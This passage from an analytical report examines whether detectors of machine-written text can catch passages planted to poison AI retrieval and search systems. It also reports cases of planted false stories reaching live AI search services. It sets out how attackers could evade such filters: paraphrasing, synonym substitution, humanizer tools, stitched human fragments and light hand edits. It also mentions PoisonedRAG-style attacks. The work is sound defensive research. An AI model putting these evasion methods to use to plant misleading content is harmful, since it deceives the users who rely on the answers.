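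The highest estimate comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026), by the search-marketing company Graphite. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite ran three commercial detectors on a sample of 55,400 English-language articles and list articles of at least 100 words. Machine-written articles made up 36% of new ones within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and their share has stayed at around half since early 2025.

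Two studies fall in between. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* covers 5.1 million pages in all languages.

| Study | What it counted | Detector | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
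| He and Govindan | Sites in Bing results, 2025 | Binoculars | 13.6% |
| He and Govindan | Sites first archived in early 2026 | Binoculars | 20.9% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pages in any language, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | 24% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | English-only pages, August 2026 | The same | 32.8% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language sites, mid-2025 | Pangram 3 | about 35% |
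| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | about 50% |

Much of the spread comes from whether a study counted only new text or everything online. Pew's two figures come from the same archive and detector, but the share rose from 10% to 35% when Bestvater and colleagues left out pages from before ChatGPT. The 35% figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages include a publication date and those pages are not a random selection, according to Pew Research Center's methodology.

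Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written also depend on whether they count sites or pages. In He and Govindan's data, a single advertising account collects the revenue from 18 mostly machine-written sites on subjects such as recipes. A count of pages could include all of their posts, which number more than 290,000 in total, while a count of sites would add only 18. Dolezal and colleagues judged each site by the longest paragraph on one page.

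Studies also differ on whether to count text that a model has only edited. DeGenTWeb tries to exclude it, while *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* and Dolezal and colleagues include it.

The hardest difference to explain is between 10% and 32.8% for English pages archived a month apart. Both studies sampled Common Crawl, and both relied mainly on Open Pangram. Pew reported the share of pages that the detector flagged. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* also estimated how often its detectors were wrong, and corrected for it. Its statistical model is an elaborate version of a simple formula:

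machine-written share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Open Pangram flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, which gives its false positive rate. Its true positive rate was 72% on a benchmark of fully machine-written English text. Correcting Pew's 10% for these two rates gives (10 − 1) / (72 − 1), or about 13%, which is still far below 32.8%. The two results would agree only if Open Pangram had caught about 28% of the machine-written pages in Pew's sample.

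The detector may have caught much less than it did on the benchmark, since Pew chose a threshold that flagged few human pages. The studies also selected pages differently. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text and found long pages about twice as likely as short ones to be machine-written. These differences probably explain some of the gap, but how much is unclear. For now, 10% and 33% are best treated as the ends of a plausible range for English web pages.

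None of the studies sampled what a retrieval system returns. The Bing figure comes closest, but it covers only how-to questions. The share also varies by type of site. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates 29.5% for pages on .com domains, 14.6% on .org domains, and about 6% on .edu and .gov domains. Long pages produce more passages than short ones, and some retrievers favour machine-written text, so the share among retrieved passages could well be higher than the share of pages. The calculations below use a round 20% as a stand-in, based on counts of sites and pages because nobody has counted passages.

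### Human text that detectors flag

Anyone who uses a detector of machine-written text to look for planted passages will get two kinds of false alarm. In the first, the detector flags a passage that a person wrote. In the second, it correctly identifies a passage as machine-written, but nobody planted it.

He and Govindan give an example of how errors about authorship accumulate. If 5% of sites are machine-written and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about one in six flagged sites is human-written, even if the detector catches every machine-written one. If 20% of sites are machine-written, the same detector is wrong about only one flagged site in 26. As machine-written text spreads, a flag therefore becomes more reliable evidence of machine authorship but weaker evidence of an attack.

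He and Govindan looked at the 20 human-written sites from 2014 their system flagged, and found two main causes of these false alarms. Some sites, such as the one hosting the Bible, contained text that the detector's underlying model had memorised. On others, such as a Hewlett-Packard shop, the extraction software had left in boilerplate, including the disclaimers at the foot of the page. A retrieval system that cuts pages into chunks could easily turn such a disclaimer into a separate passage.

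*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* offers much more data, from two detectors run on 1.3 million English-only pages from before 2022. With thresholds chosen to wrongly flag 1% of the human text in standard test collections, the detectors wrongly flagged 3% to 4.5% of these web pages.

| Pages archived before 2022 | Flagged by Open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
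| .com domains | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov domains | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu domains | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English plus another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Open Pangram's errors cluster on particular sites, so the researchers suspect that it reacts to page templates. Its false-alarm rate of 28.5% on bilingual pages would make it almost useless for a corpus with many of them. Binoculars wrongly flags short text more often. A page of 500 to 900 characters has roughly 80 to 150 words, about the size of a typical passage in a retrieval system, so the 6.9% rate for such pages is probably a better guide for a defender than 3.0%. The rate may be higher for still shorter text. In a small test by Dolezal and colleagues, Binoculars wrongly flagged 18% of human texts between 11 and 50 words long, and very few longer ones.

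*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) gives more detail on the 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged most essays by non-native speakers of English. They made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The essays that all seven flagged had especially low perplexity, probably because the writers used a limited range of common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the word choice in the non-native speakers' essays, the detectors flagged significantly fewer of them.

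Newer evidence is mixed. *Style as a Confound* ran its 13 detectors on almost 105,000 documents, mostly academic, written by non-native speakers between 2018 and 2022. Binoculars flagged almost none, and three other detectors flagged fewer than 1%. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and an old RoBERTa detector flagged 93%. The simplest detector, which uses only the rank of each token in a language model's predictions, flagged every document.

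The extreme results probably reflect the choice of threshold more than the writers' English. The study converted each detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5, without adjusting the threshold for any detector. It also had no comparison group of native speakers, so it can't show whether non-native writers are at a disadvantage. It does show that a defender can't rely on a detector's default setting, since the detectors' false positive rates on the same documents ranged from 0% to 100%.

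Text length may also matter. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a report by Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism and AI detection to schools. Turnitin found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Most passages in retrieval systems are shorter than that.

A second detector can remove most errors of this kind. Open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged only 0.3% of the English and bilingual pages from before 2022, about the rate expected if their errors were independent. But both detectors often correctly flag machine-written text, so requiring two flags removes far fewer of the harmless machine-written passages.

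### Machine-written text that nobody planted

He and Govindan also studied the purpose of sites whose text was mostly machine-written. In the Common Crawl sample, 80% of these sites had a clear financial motive, such as selling a service or running advertisements, compared with 60% of other sites. Many belonged to small businesses, including plumbers, heating contractors and clinics, that had used a model to fill their pages. Others were blogs about pet birds or gemstones and had no visible source of income.

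Some of this text is meant to manipulate search rankings. One group of 32 nearly identical sites carries no advertisements and links to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links to raise sites in search results. The owners still seem to want to bring traffic to those customers rather than plant a false answer to a particular question.

"Harmless" here means only that nobody planted the text to mislead the system; the text may still be wrong. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web became less accurate as machine-written text spread. They extracted factual claims from sites in each of 33 monthly samples and paid 50 people to check them. The share of false claims was not significantly higher in months with more machine-written text; if anything, the correlation was slightly negative. This is weak evidence because it compares a small number of months rather than individual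 pages, but it does not support the idea that discarding every machine-written page would make answers more accurate.

### How much a flag is worth

Four rates determine how strongly a flag indicates an attack: the detector's true positive rate t, its false positive rate f, the share a of planted passages that are machine-written, and the share h of legitimate passages that are machine-written.

The detector can flag a planted passage in two ways. Either a model wrote the passage and the detector catches it, or a person wrote it and the detector makes a mistake. The same is true of a legitimate passage. Adding up the two possibilities gives

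P(flag | planted) = a × t + (1 − a) × f

P(flag | legitimate) = h × t + (1 − h) × f

The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second:

likelihood ratio = (a × t + (1 − a) × f) / (h × t + (1 − h) × f)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged passage was planted equal the odds before the flag multiplied by this ratio. The formula assumes that the detector responds only to whether a person or a machine wrote the passage, and that it flags planted and harmless machine-written passages equally often.

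Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 passages, and an attacker planted 10 of them. Language models wrote 90% of the planted passages and 20% of the legitimate ones. A good detector flags 90% of the machine-written passages and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones.

| Passages | Number | Flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, machine-written | 9 | 8.1 |
| Planted, human-written | 1 | 0.01 |
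| Legitimate, machine-written | 1,998 | 1,798 |
| Legitimate, human-written | 7,992 | 80 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,886 |

The detector flags about 8 planted passages and 1,878 legitimate ones, so only about one in 230 flagged passages is planted, a precision of 0.43%. It flags 81.1% of planted passages and 18.8% of legitimate ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4.3.

Only 80 of the 1,878 false alarms are mistakes about authorship, and a better detector can remove only those. With a perfect detector, t is 1 and f is 0, so the formula reduces to a/h, which is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, only slightly higher than before. The perfect detector flags 9 planted passages and 1,998 legitimate ones. It produces more false alarms than the imperfect detector because it also catches the 200 harmless machine-written passages that the imperfect one missed.

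The ratio was much higher when legitimate machine-written text was rare. With h at 2%, He and Govindan's figure for sites that first appeared in late 2022, the same imperfect detector has a ratio of about 29. Improving the detector also helps more when h is low. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the ratio from 29 to 43 when h is 2%, but only from 4.3 to 4.5 when h is 20%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of h, chosen to match the range of estimates for the web. Everything else stays the same.

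| Legitimate passages that are machine-written | Likelihood ratio | Ratio with a perfect detector | Precision with 10 planted in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29 | 45 | 2.8% |
| 10% | 8.2 | 9 | 0.81% |
| 20% | 4.3 | 4.5 | 0.43% |
| 35% | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.25% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.18% |

The attacker's choices matter as much as the state of the web. A flag is evidence of an attack only if a is greater than h, that is, if attackers use models more often than everyone else. If attackers wrote half of their passages by hand, the ratio at 20% would fall from 4.3 to 2.4. If they wrote 90% by hand, it would be about 0.5, and a flag would be mild evidence that the passage is legitimate.

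An attacker can get the same effect by using a newer model. Suppose the detector catches only 11% of the attacker's text, as Pangram 4 did with proofs by GPT-6 Astra, but still catches 90% of the older machine-written text elsewhere in the corpus. It then flags about 10% of planted passages and 18.8% of legitimate ones, so the ratio of the two rates is again about 0.5. Deleting every flagged passage would remove a larger share of the legitimate passages than of the planted ones, leaving the attacker with less competition.

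### One planted passage among five

The corpus-wide calculation may be too pessimistic for a filter that checks only the retrieved passages. If an attacker has targeted the user's question, planted passages make up a much larger share of the results than of the corpus.

Suppose the system retrieves five passages for an attacked question, and one of them is planted. Before any flag, the odds that a given passage is the planted one are 1 to 4, compared with 1 to 999 in the whole corpus. A flag multiplies these odds by 4.3, making them slightly better than 1 to 1. The probability that a flagged passage is planted is therefore about 52%, compared with 0.43% when the same detector is applied to the whole corpus. Over 100 such questions, the detector would flag about 81 of the 100 planted passages and 75 of the 400 legitimate ones.

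This figure depends on h too. It would be 88% if 2% of legitimate passages were machine-written, and 31% if half were. It also rises with the number of planted passages. If three of the five are planted, as could happen with an attack like PoisonedRAG, the probability that a flagged passage is planted is 87%, but only two legitimate passages are left for answering the question.

The 52% is misleading for a system that deletes what it flags, because the system doesn't know which questions are under attack. On an ordinary question, the same detector flags almost one of the five passages on average, and about 65% of ordinary questions lose at least one passage. If one question in 100 is under attack and each attacked question has one planted passage, fewer than 1% of flagged passages are planted.

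Most of the improvement from under 1% to 52% comes from knowing that the question is under attack, which a defender might learn by investigating a user's complaint about a wrong answer. In this example, that knowledge raises the odds that a retrieved passage is poisoned from 1:499 to 1:4, a factor of about 125. The detector's flag multiplies the odds by 4.3.

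## Tests of paraphrasing, mixed authorship and human editing

The likelihood ratio of 4.3 in the last section depends on the detector catching 90% of an attacker's machine-written passages. People who put harmless machine-written text online have little reason to hide how they wrote it, but an attacker who expects a filter has a reason to disguise it, and can reword a passage, mix it with human writing or edit it by hand.

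### Rewording

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a paraphrasing model called DIPPER and ran it on texts of about 300 tokens. At a 1% false positive rate, DetectGPT detected 70.3% of GPT-2's texts before paraphrasing and 4.6% afterwards. DetectGPT was already fragile without paraphrasing, detecting only 14.3% of the original texts from a larger model, OPT-13B. After this paper, paraphrasing became the standard stress test for detectors.

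More recent detectors resist DIPPER much better. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors on 720 machine-written and 1,440 human texts from the RAID benchmark. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts, then measured how many machine-written texts it caught when the texts were untouched, paraphrased once by DIPPER, or had about a fifth of their words replaced by synonyms. The table gives results for six of the nine detectors.

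| Detector | Untouched | Paraphrased | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 69% | 59% | 22% |
| Lastde, another statistical detector | 41% | 18% | 9% |
| Average log-likelihood | 21% | 6% | 9% |
| RADAR, a classifier trained to resist paraphrasing | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 19% | 17% |

DIPPER is itself a language model, so it replaces one model's predictable wording with its own. That probably explains why paraphrasing hurt Binoculars so little. Its AUROC rose from 85% to 94%, while its detection rate at the 1% threshold fell. Both happened because paraphrasing made the machine-written texts more alike. Fewer scored as very human, which raised AUROC, but fewer had the extreme scores needed to pass a strict threshold. A defender who looked only at AUROC would conclude that paraphrasing helps the detector.

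Replacing words with synonyms weakened detection more than paraphrasing with DIPPER did, even though it changed the text less. By one automatic measure, it also preserved the meaning slightly better. It changed only 21% of the words but moved the average Binoculars score of machine-written texts about 74% of the way towards the average human score. If the new words had been only as surprising as ordinary human ones, the score should have moved roughly 21% of the way. A synonym that replaces a model's first choice is often a word that neither a model nor a person would have used there, and it can also make the words after it harder to predict.

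The two trained classifiers' detection rates fell less because they don't rely on the probability of each word, but they had initially caught fewer than a quarter of the texts.

For eight of the nine detectors, results depended more on which model wrote the text than on any of the attacks. This fits with Binoculars' failure on websites written by the newest models.

Tools built to evade detectors are more effective at it than a general paraphraser. Shportko and Verbitsky put 201 machine-written texts through one such commercial tool and mixed the results with 201 human texts. The F1 score fell from 0.75 to 0.55 for Binoculars, from 0.76 to 0.66 for RoBERTa, and from 0.72 to 0.67 for the crude classifier with five features. Combining all three detectors gave the best score before the attack, 0.81, but that fell to 0.67 after it. They did not fix a false positive rate, so these figures are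 hard to compare with the table above. A detector that flagged all 402 texts would also score 0.67 by the usual formula, so the combined detector may have had little ability left to tell machine-written text from human text.

Results for commercial detectors conflict. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero caught fewer than 4% of machine rewrites of scientific abstracts after humanizing tools had processed them. Earlier studies had found Pangram robust when a second model reworded text to seem human. Both findings can be right, because the tools and detectors keep changing in response to each other, and scientific abstracts were already among the hardest texts for Pangram.

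### How the damage grows with the number of changed words

The experiments so far apply each change at one strength. In *Beyond Easy Wins*, Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025) built a benchmark called SHIELD that varies the strength. It contains 87,500 human texts from before 2021, in seven styles from news to product reviews, and seven rewrites of each text by small open models. A program then replaces a chosen share of the words in the rewrites, from 10% to 100%, either at random or by targeting words that models use more than people do.

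SHIELD also replaces the ordinary AUROC with a weighted version that counts low false positive rates most. The weight halves by the time the false positive rate reaches 5%. On texts by Llama 3.1 8B, random replacement had these effects:

| Detector | AUROC, before and after | Weighted AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 95% → 84% | 74% → 45% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 95% → 82% | 80% → 48% |
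| Average log-likelihood | 82% → 41% | 36% → 8% |
| RADAR | 80% → 88% | 42% → 52% |

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT still have respectable AUROC scores, but they lost about two-fifths of their performance in the range where a defender would have to operate. The six statistical detectors did worse than their baseline at every strength. The highest strengths matter less for planted passages, because a passage with every content word replaced would no longer name Tim Cook or OpenAI and so could not serve its purpose.

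Changes that readers can't see can also make human text look machine-written. Text from web pages and documents sometimes contains hidden characters or letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. When Shill and Nandi added invisible characters to human texts, the log-likelihood detector flagged 98% of them at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Simple cleaning removed the characters and brought the rate back to 1%. A retrieval system should therefore clean its text before running a detector, although cleaning can't undo synonym substitution or paraphrasing.

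### Detectors designed to survive rewriting

RADAR's developers trained it against a paraphraser that was itself trained to evade detection, and in SHIELD the word changes raised RADAR's AUROC. But Shill and Nandi found that at the threshold where RADAR flagged 1% of full-length human texts, it flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words. Fast-DetectGPT kept its false positive rate at 1% on 50-word texts, but its detection rate fell from 72% to 32%. Binoculars' performance was steady at every length, contrary to the short-text results described earlier. This may be because RAID's older models write so predictably that 50 words are enough to detect them.

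Hao and colleagues tried a different signal, the relation between a text and its topic. The idea is that a model often expands a short instruction into a full text, and that this relation survives paraphrasing. Their detector uses a small language model to write a title for the text. It then measures how much the title helps the model predict the text, how well the text predicts the title, and how strongly the model attends to the title while processing the text. A simple classifier uses these measurements to decide whether a machine wrote the text.

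The detector had an AUROC of 96% on texts that models had rewritten, polished or expanded, compared with 70% for RADAR, the next best, and 68% for Binoculars. Replacing the title with an unrelated string of words lowered its F1 score only from 94 to 91, so most of its success can't come from the match between title and text. Part of its success may come from training, because it was trained on the same kind of text it was tested on, while Binoculars had no training. When Hao and colleagues trained the detector on academic writing and tested it on 20 other subjects, its average F1 score was 80.

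The detector takes about three seconds per document. At that rate, one machine would need about three months to check the 2.7 million texts in the Natural Questions corpus, but 15 seconds to check five retrieved passages.

Krishna and colleagues proposed detecting machine-written text by its meaning rather than its style. The company that runs a language model would store everything the model writes. To check a text, it would search this store for an output with a similar meaning, so rewording the text would make little difference. With 15 million stored outputs, the search found 97% of paraphrased book passages and 80% of paraphrased Wikipedia-style passages, at a 1% false positive rate.

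The scheme covers only models whose providers take part, and an attacker can run an open model privately. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that the scheme's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to below 60% after five rounds of paraphrasing. They also showed that people can make the scheme flag human writing. If someone asks the model to paraphrase a human text, the paraphrase enters the store of model outputs, and the original then matches it. If a retrieval system deletes every match, an attacker could use this to remove the genuine article that contradicts a planted one.

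### Text assembled from human writing

Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, tested how detectors handle text that a model assembles mostly from human writing. They gave each model a story prompt and 1,500 random paragraphs from published books, and asked for a story of about 500 words with 90% of its text copied word for word from those paragraphs. They call these stories Frankentexts.

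Pangram classified 59% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's Frankentexts and 79% of GPT-5's as human, but none of the models' ordinary stories. Gemini had copied 75% of the text in its Frankentexts, and GPT-5 had copied 82%. Pangram labelled many of the other Frankentexts "mixed", which is the most accurate description. When the researchers asked for less copying, Pangram flagged more of the texts. A Frankentext by Gemini cost about 80 cents, roughly 100 times as much as an ordinary story. A judging model found only 42% of GPT-5's Frankentexts coherent.

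News articles are closer to what an attacker would plant. For 100 real headlines, Gemini assembled articles from fragments of other news stories, copying about two-thirds of the text. Pangram flagged 41% of them as mixed or machine-written. Some of the articles quoted people and institutions that don't exist.

Random fragments are poorly suited to building a planted passage because they are unlikely to include the false claim an attacker needs, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. An attacker could more simply take a genuine article about OpenAI and change the name. If a person made that change, there would be no machine-written text to detect. No published test seems to have measured how current detectors handle a human-written article with a single false fact. The closest evidence comes from the Frankentexts and from the study by Pan and colleagues, in which a classifier trained on other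 data could not tell lightly revised articles from genuine ones.

The altered article is almost identical to one that exists elsewhere, a weakness that a defender could exploit without determining who wrote it. Pham and colleagues suggest matching suspicious texts against their sources. A commercial plagiarism checker flagged only 10% to 21% of the Frankentexts, depending on the model, but the researchers expect better results when the checker has access to the source texts. A defender whose corpus includes the original article could compare the two versions and see which fact differs.

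### Grading the extent of editing

Some newer detectors estimate how much of a text a model changed. *MixDetect* splits this estimate into scope, which is roughly the share of the text that a model touched, and intensity, which is how heavily the model changed that share. The overall score is the product of the two. A light polish of a whole article might have a scope of 1 and an intensity of 0.1, while a complete rewrite of one sentence in ten might have a scope of 0.1 and an intensity of 1. Both score 0.1 overall, but the second deserves more attention from someone looking for an inserted claim. MixDetect can in principle tell them apart because it scores each word.

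Its evidence is still stylistic. Shan and colleagues found that "notably" is 27 times as frequent in text edited by a model as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times. Polishing introduces these words, but replacing Sam Altman with Tim Cook does not. EditLens, another graded detector, treats scores below 0.16 as human and scores above 0.63 as fully generated. A human-written article with one changed name would presumably stay well within the human range.

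People can also edit a model's draft. This lowers MixDetect's score, while editing human text hardly changes it, as should be the case for a graded detector. How much editing it takes to get past an ordinary detector depends on the model. Suppose again that a certain model's text averages 0.80 on Binoculars and human text averages 1.00. If a person replaces the model's words with ones typical of human text, about half of them have to change before the average passes the threshold of 0.901. The newest models already average more than 0.94, so their drafts need no editing. Even a thorough edit of a 40-word passage takes only a few minutes, which would be tedious for an attacker with a thousand target questions but manageable for one with a single target.

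A defender could respond by flagging documents labeled "mixed", but this raises the number of false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. Counting "mixed" labels as detections and accepting less confident verdicts raised the false positive rate about tenfold, from a very low level. Pangram's rate also rose considerably when "mixed" labels counted.

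The larger problem is that detectors also flag the work of honest writers who use a model to tidy their prose. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that after a model had lightly edited human abstracts, Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of them and GPTZero between 38% and 49%. These flags are correct about machine involvement, but they increase the share of legitimate passages flagged. If half of the legitimate text in a corpus is machine-written or visibly machine-edited, the ratio in the earlier calculation falls from 4.3 to 1.8, even if no attacker tries to evade detection.

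### A mathematical limit, and the reply

Sadasivan and colleagues proved that no detector, however good, can exceed a certain AUROC. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine-written text, which is 0 if people and the model write every text equally often and 1 if no text could come from both. It says

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

In a simple example, only three texts are possible. People write them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model writes them with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The smaller probabilities for each text, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, add up to an overlap of 0.8, so TV is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. The limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 68%. The best possible detector, which ranks the texts by how much more often the model writes them than people do, reaches 63%.

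*Who Wrote This?* gives a related formula for the lowest possible error rate. If half of the texts are machine-written, this rate is (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine text. With a TV of 0.2, it is 40%. A better algorithm can't remove this error because it comes from the overlap between the two distributions. For the same reason, the true positive rate can't exceed the false positive rate plus TV. With the same TV and a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of machine-written text.

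Nobody can directly measure the total variation distance (TV) between real human and machine writing, but a detector's results set a lower bound on it. Pangram made no mistakes on Epoch AI's plain-prompt passages, so for text of that kind and length, TV is probably close to 1 and the theoretical limit on detection has no practical effect. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models improved, and their estimates did fall as GPT-2 models got larger. Detectors' results on newer models have been less consistent.

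However, an attacker can deliberately reduce the distance. The limit applies to any text the attacker plants, including text from a model that has learned the writing style of a particular group of people.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit is less severe than it seems, because a detector can often collect more text from the same source. If human and machine text differ at all, the TV between collections of n samples approaches 1 as n grows. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows at least in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is measured between single samples, so halving it requires about four times as much text.

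A simplified detector shows how evidence accumulates across sentences. Suppose each sentence has a 60% chance of looking machine-like if a model wrote it and a 40% chance if a person did, so the total variation distance (TV) for one sentence is 0.2. Suppose also that the detector labels each text according to how most of its sentences look, and that half of the texts are machine-written.

| Sentences | Correct verdicts |
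|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 15 | 79% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 100 | 98% |

Chakraborty and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments. When a simple classifier examined two texts from the same source, its AUROC rose from 73% to 97%. Paraphrasing lowered detection performance by about 15%, but longer texts were still easier to detect than short ones.

Their main example is a social media account, which may have hundreds of posts. The Tim Cook passage has three sentences, and a defender can't ask its author for more. In the simplified detector, three sentences improve on one by only five percentage points. Detection is worse on real passages, because sentences on the same subject aren't independent and because any question repeated in the passage has the same wording whether a person or a model wrote the rest.

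If the defender knew that five planted passages for the same question belonged together, the detector could judge their 15 sentences as one sample. Such pooling helped He and Govindan, who judged each website by 15 pages. An attacker can remove this benefit by spreading the passages over several websites or accounts.

### Whether a reworded passage still misleads

Rewording a poisoned passage to evade detection would defeat its purpose if the passage no longer reached the model or no longer influenced its answer. The evidence suggests that facts survive rewording well. Sadasivan and colleagues had a Llama 2 model answer questions about 200 passages, one question per passage, using the passage as its source. The model answered correctly 97% of the time from the original passages, 95.5% after DIPPER had paraphrased them five times in succession, and 97% when another Llama 2 model did the paraphrasing.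 Human raters were somewhat stricter, judging that 70% of DIPPER's paraphrases and 83% of Llama 2's preserved the content well.

That test doesn't cover retrieval, and it covers only part of the generation condition, since the model had one passage and nothing that contradicted it. A retriever that matches words, such as BM25, will rank a passage lower if synonyms replace the words it shares with the question. Retrievers that compare vectors should be more tolerant of synonyms. The retriever in Kumar and Sahaym's test still found most of the PoisonedRAG passages after the repeated question was deleted from them, which is a much larger change than replacing a few words with synonyms. A passage reworded to look human might also lose the small ranking advantage that some retrievers give machine-written text.

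More direct evidence comes from defences that use paraphrasing against the attacker. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack whose passages were optimised in advance to survive reranking and paraphrasing. Across five question sets, the attack succeeded for 27.5% of questions without any defence and 28.2% with a paraphrasing defence, so it evidently didn't depend on exact wording. With the defence, success fell from 62% to 58% on scientific claims and rose from 18% to 26% on financial questions, but with about 50 questions per set, neither difference means much.

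No test has reworded one set of planted passages and measured detection, retrieval and the final answers together. Heavy rewording may make the passages harder to detect but less effective, because it begins to change names and figures. But the attacker in the PoisonedRAG experiments already checks each passage against a model before planting it, and could use the same check to discard rewordings that fail.

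### What evasion does to the value of a flag

In the running example, language models wrote 90% of the planted passages and 20% of the legitimate ones, and the detector flags 90% of machine-written and 1% of human-written text. Now suppose that rewording reduces its detection rate on the attacker's machine-written passages to 30%, as low as Binoculars fell with synonyms. The harmless text stays as it was. The detector then flags

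0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 27.1%

of planted passages and still 18.8% of legitimate ones, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4.3 to about 1.4.

| Attacker's machine-written passages detected | Planted passages flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.1% | 4.3 |
| 60% | 54.1% | 2.9 |
| 30% | 27.1% | 1.4 |
| 21% | 19.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.5 |
| 4% | 3.7% | 0.2 |

If the detector catches about 21% of planted passages, it is equally likely to flag planted and legitimate ones, so a flag gives no information about whether a passage was planted. Below that rate, a flag is weak evidence that a passage is legitimate. At the rate of under 4% reported for humanised abstracts, legitimate passages would be about five times as likely as planted ones to be flagged.

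Rewording also has a large effect when the system already knows that a question is under attack. If one of five retrieved passages is planted, a flagged passage has a 52% chance of being the planted one before rewording and a 26% chance afterward, when the ratio is 1.4. That is only slightly more than the 20% the defender would assume without a detector.

The ratio falls this far because only the attacker's text has become harder to detect. If everyone moved to newer models and detection fell to 30% for all machine-written text, the detector would flag 27.1% of planted passages and 6.8% of legitimate ones. It would miss most planted passages, but the ratio would be 4.0, almost the same as before.

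## Reports of planted content in live AI search

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that language models write 90% of planted passages, and the value of a flag depends heavily on that assumption. Cases where planted text has reached a working AI search service are the obvious source for the real figure. Several came to light in 2026, but few of the reports identify who or what wrote the text.

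### The hot dog ranking and the rabies story

Thomas Germain's hot dog ranking is the clearest case of planted text written by a human, because Germain has described writing it. *The AI Slop Loop*, by lilyraynyc, reports that Google and ChatGPT repeated the ranking but Anthropic's Claude did not. A reader of Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) claims to have done much the same to the free chatbots on the search engine DuckDuckGo by writing a comment. An accurate detector of machine-written text would not have flagged the ranking or the comment.

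It is less clear who wrote the posts in r/poisonai, a Reddit group that posts false stories for AI systems to pick up. The group started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. In June, DuckDuckGo showed users a search summary stating that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) quotes one of the posts behind this summary. In the post, Trump catches rabies when the vice president, JD Vance, whose age is given as 205, bites him. According to AdNews, such groups imitate first-person human stories, which AI companies value, but the quoted post reads more like a news bulletin.

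The summary may not have taken the story directly from Reddit. The AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* page records that it cited a false article from the site WKNA49, alongside an unrelated ABC News report. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, Dellinger (2026) blames the error partly on the AI inventing connections between its sources. DuckDuckGo replied that someone had "deliberately tricked" its software, and corrected the answer.

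None of these reports identifies who wrote the posts or the article. The sillier details suggest that people wrote them for fun, but a model can produce similar details on request. The quoted passage has just under 80 words, barely above Pangram 3.1's 75-word minimum, so a detector's result would be weak evidence of whether a person or a model wrote it. Reddit has not acted against the group because it considers the posts satire. A person could reasonably read them that way, but the search summary presented the claim as news.

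### Pages that researchers planted

Researchers who plant content themselves know who or what wrote it. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Grok and the Chinese services Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek. They first asked 120 questions to find out which websites each service cites most. Then they published articles on popular sites that let ordinary users post, such as Medium and the Chinese portal Sohu.

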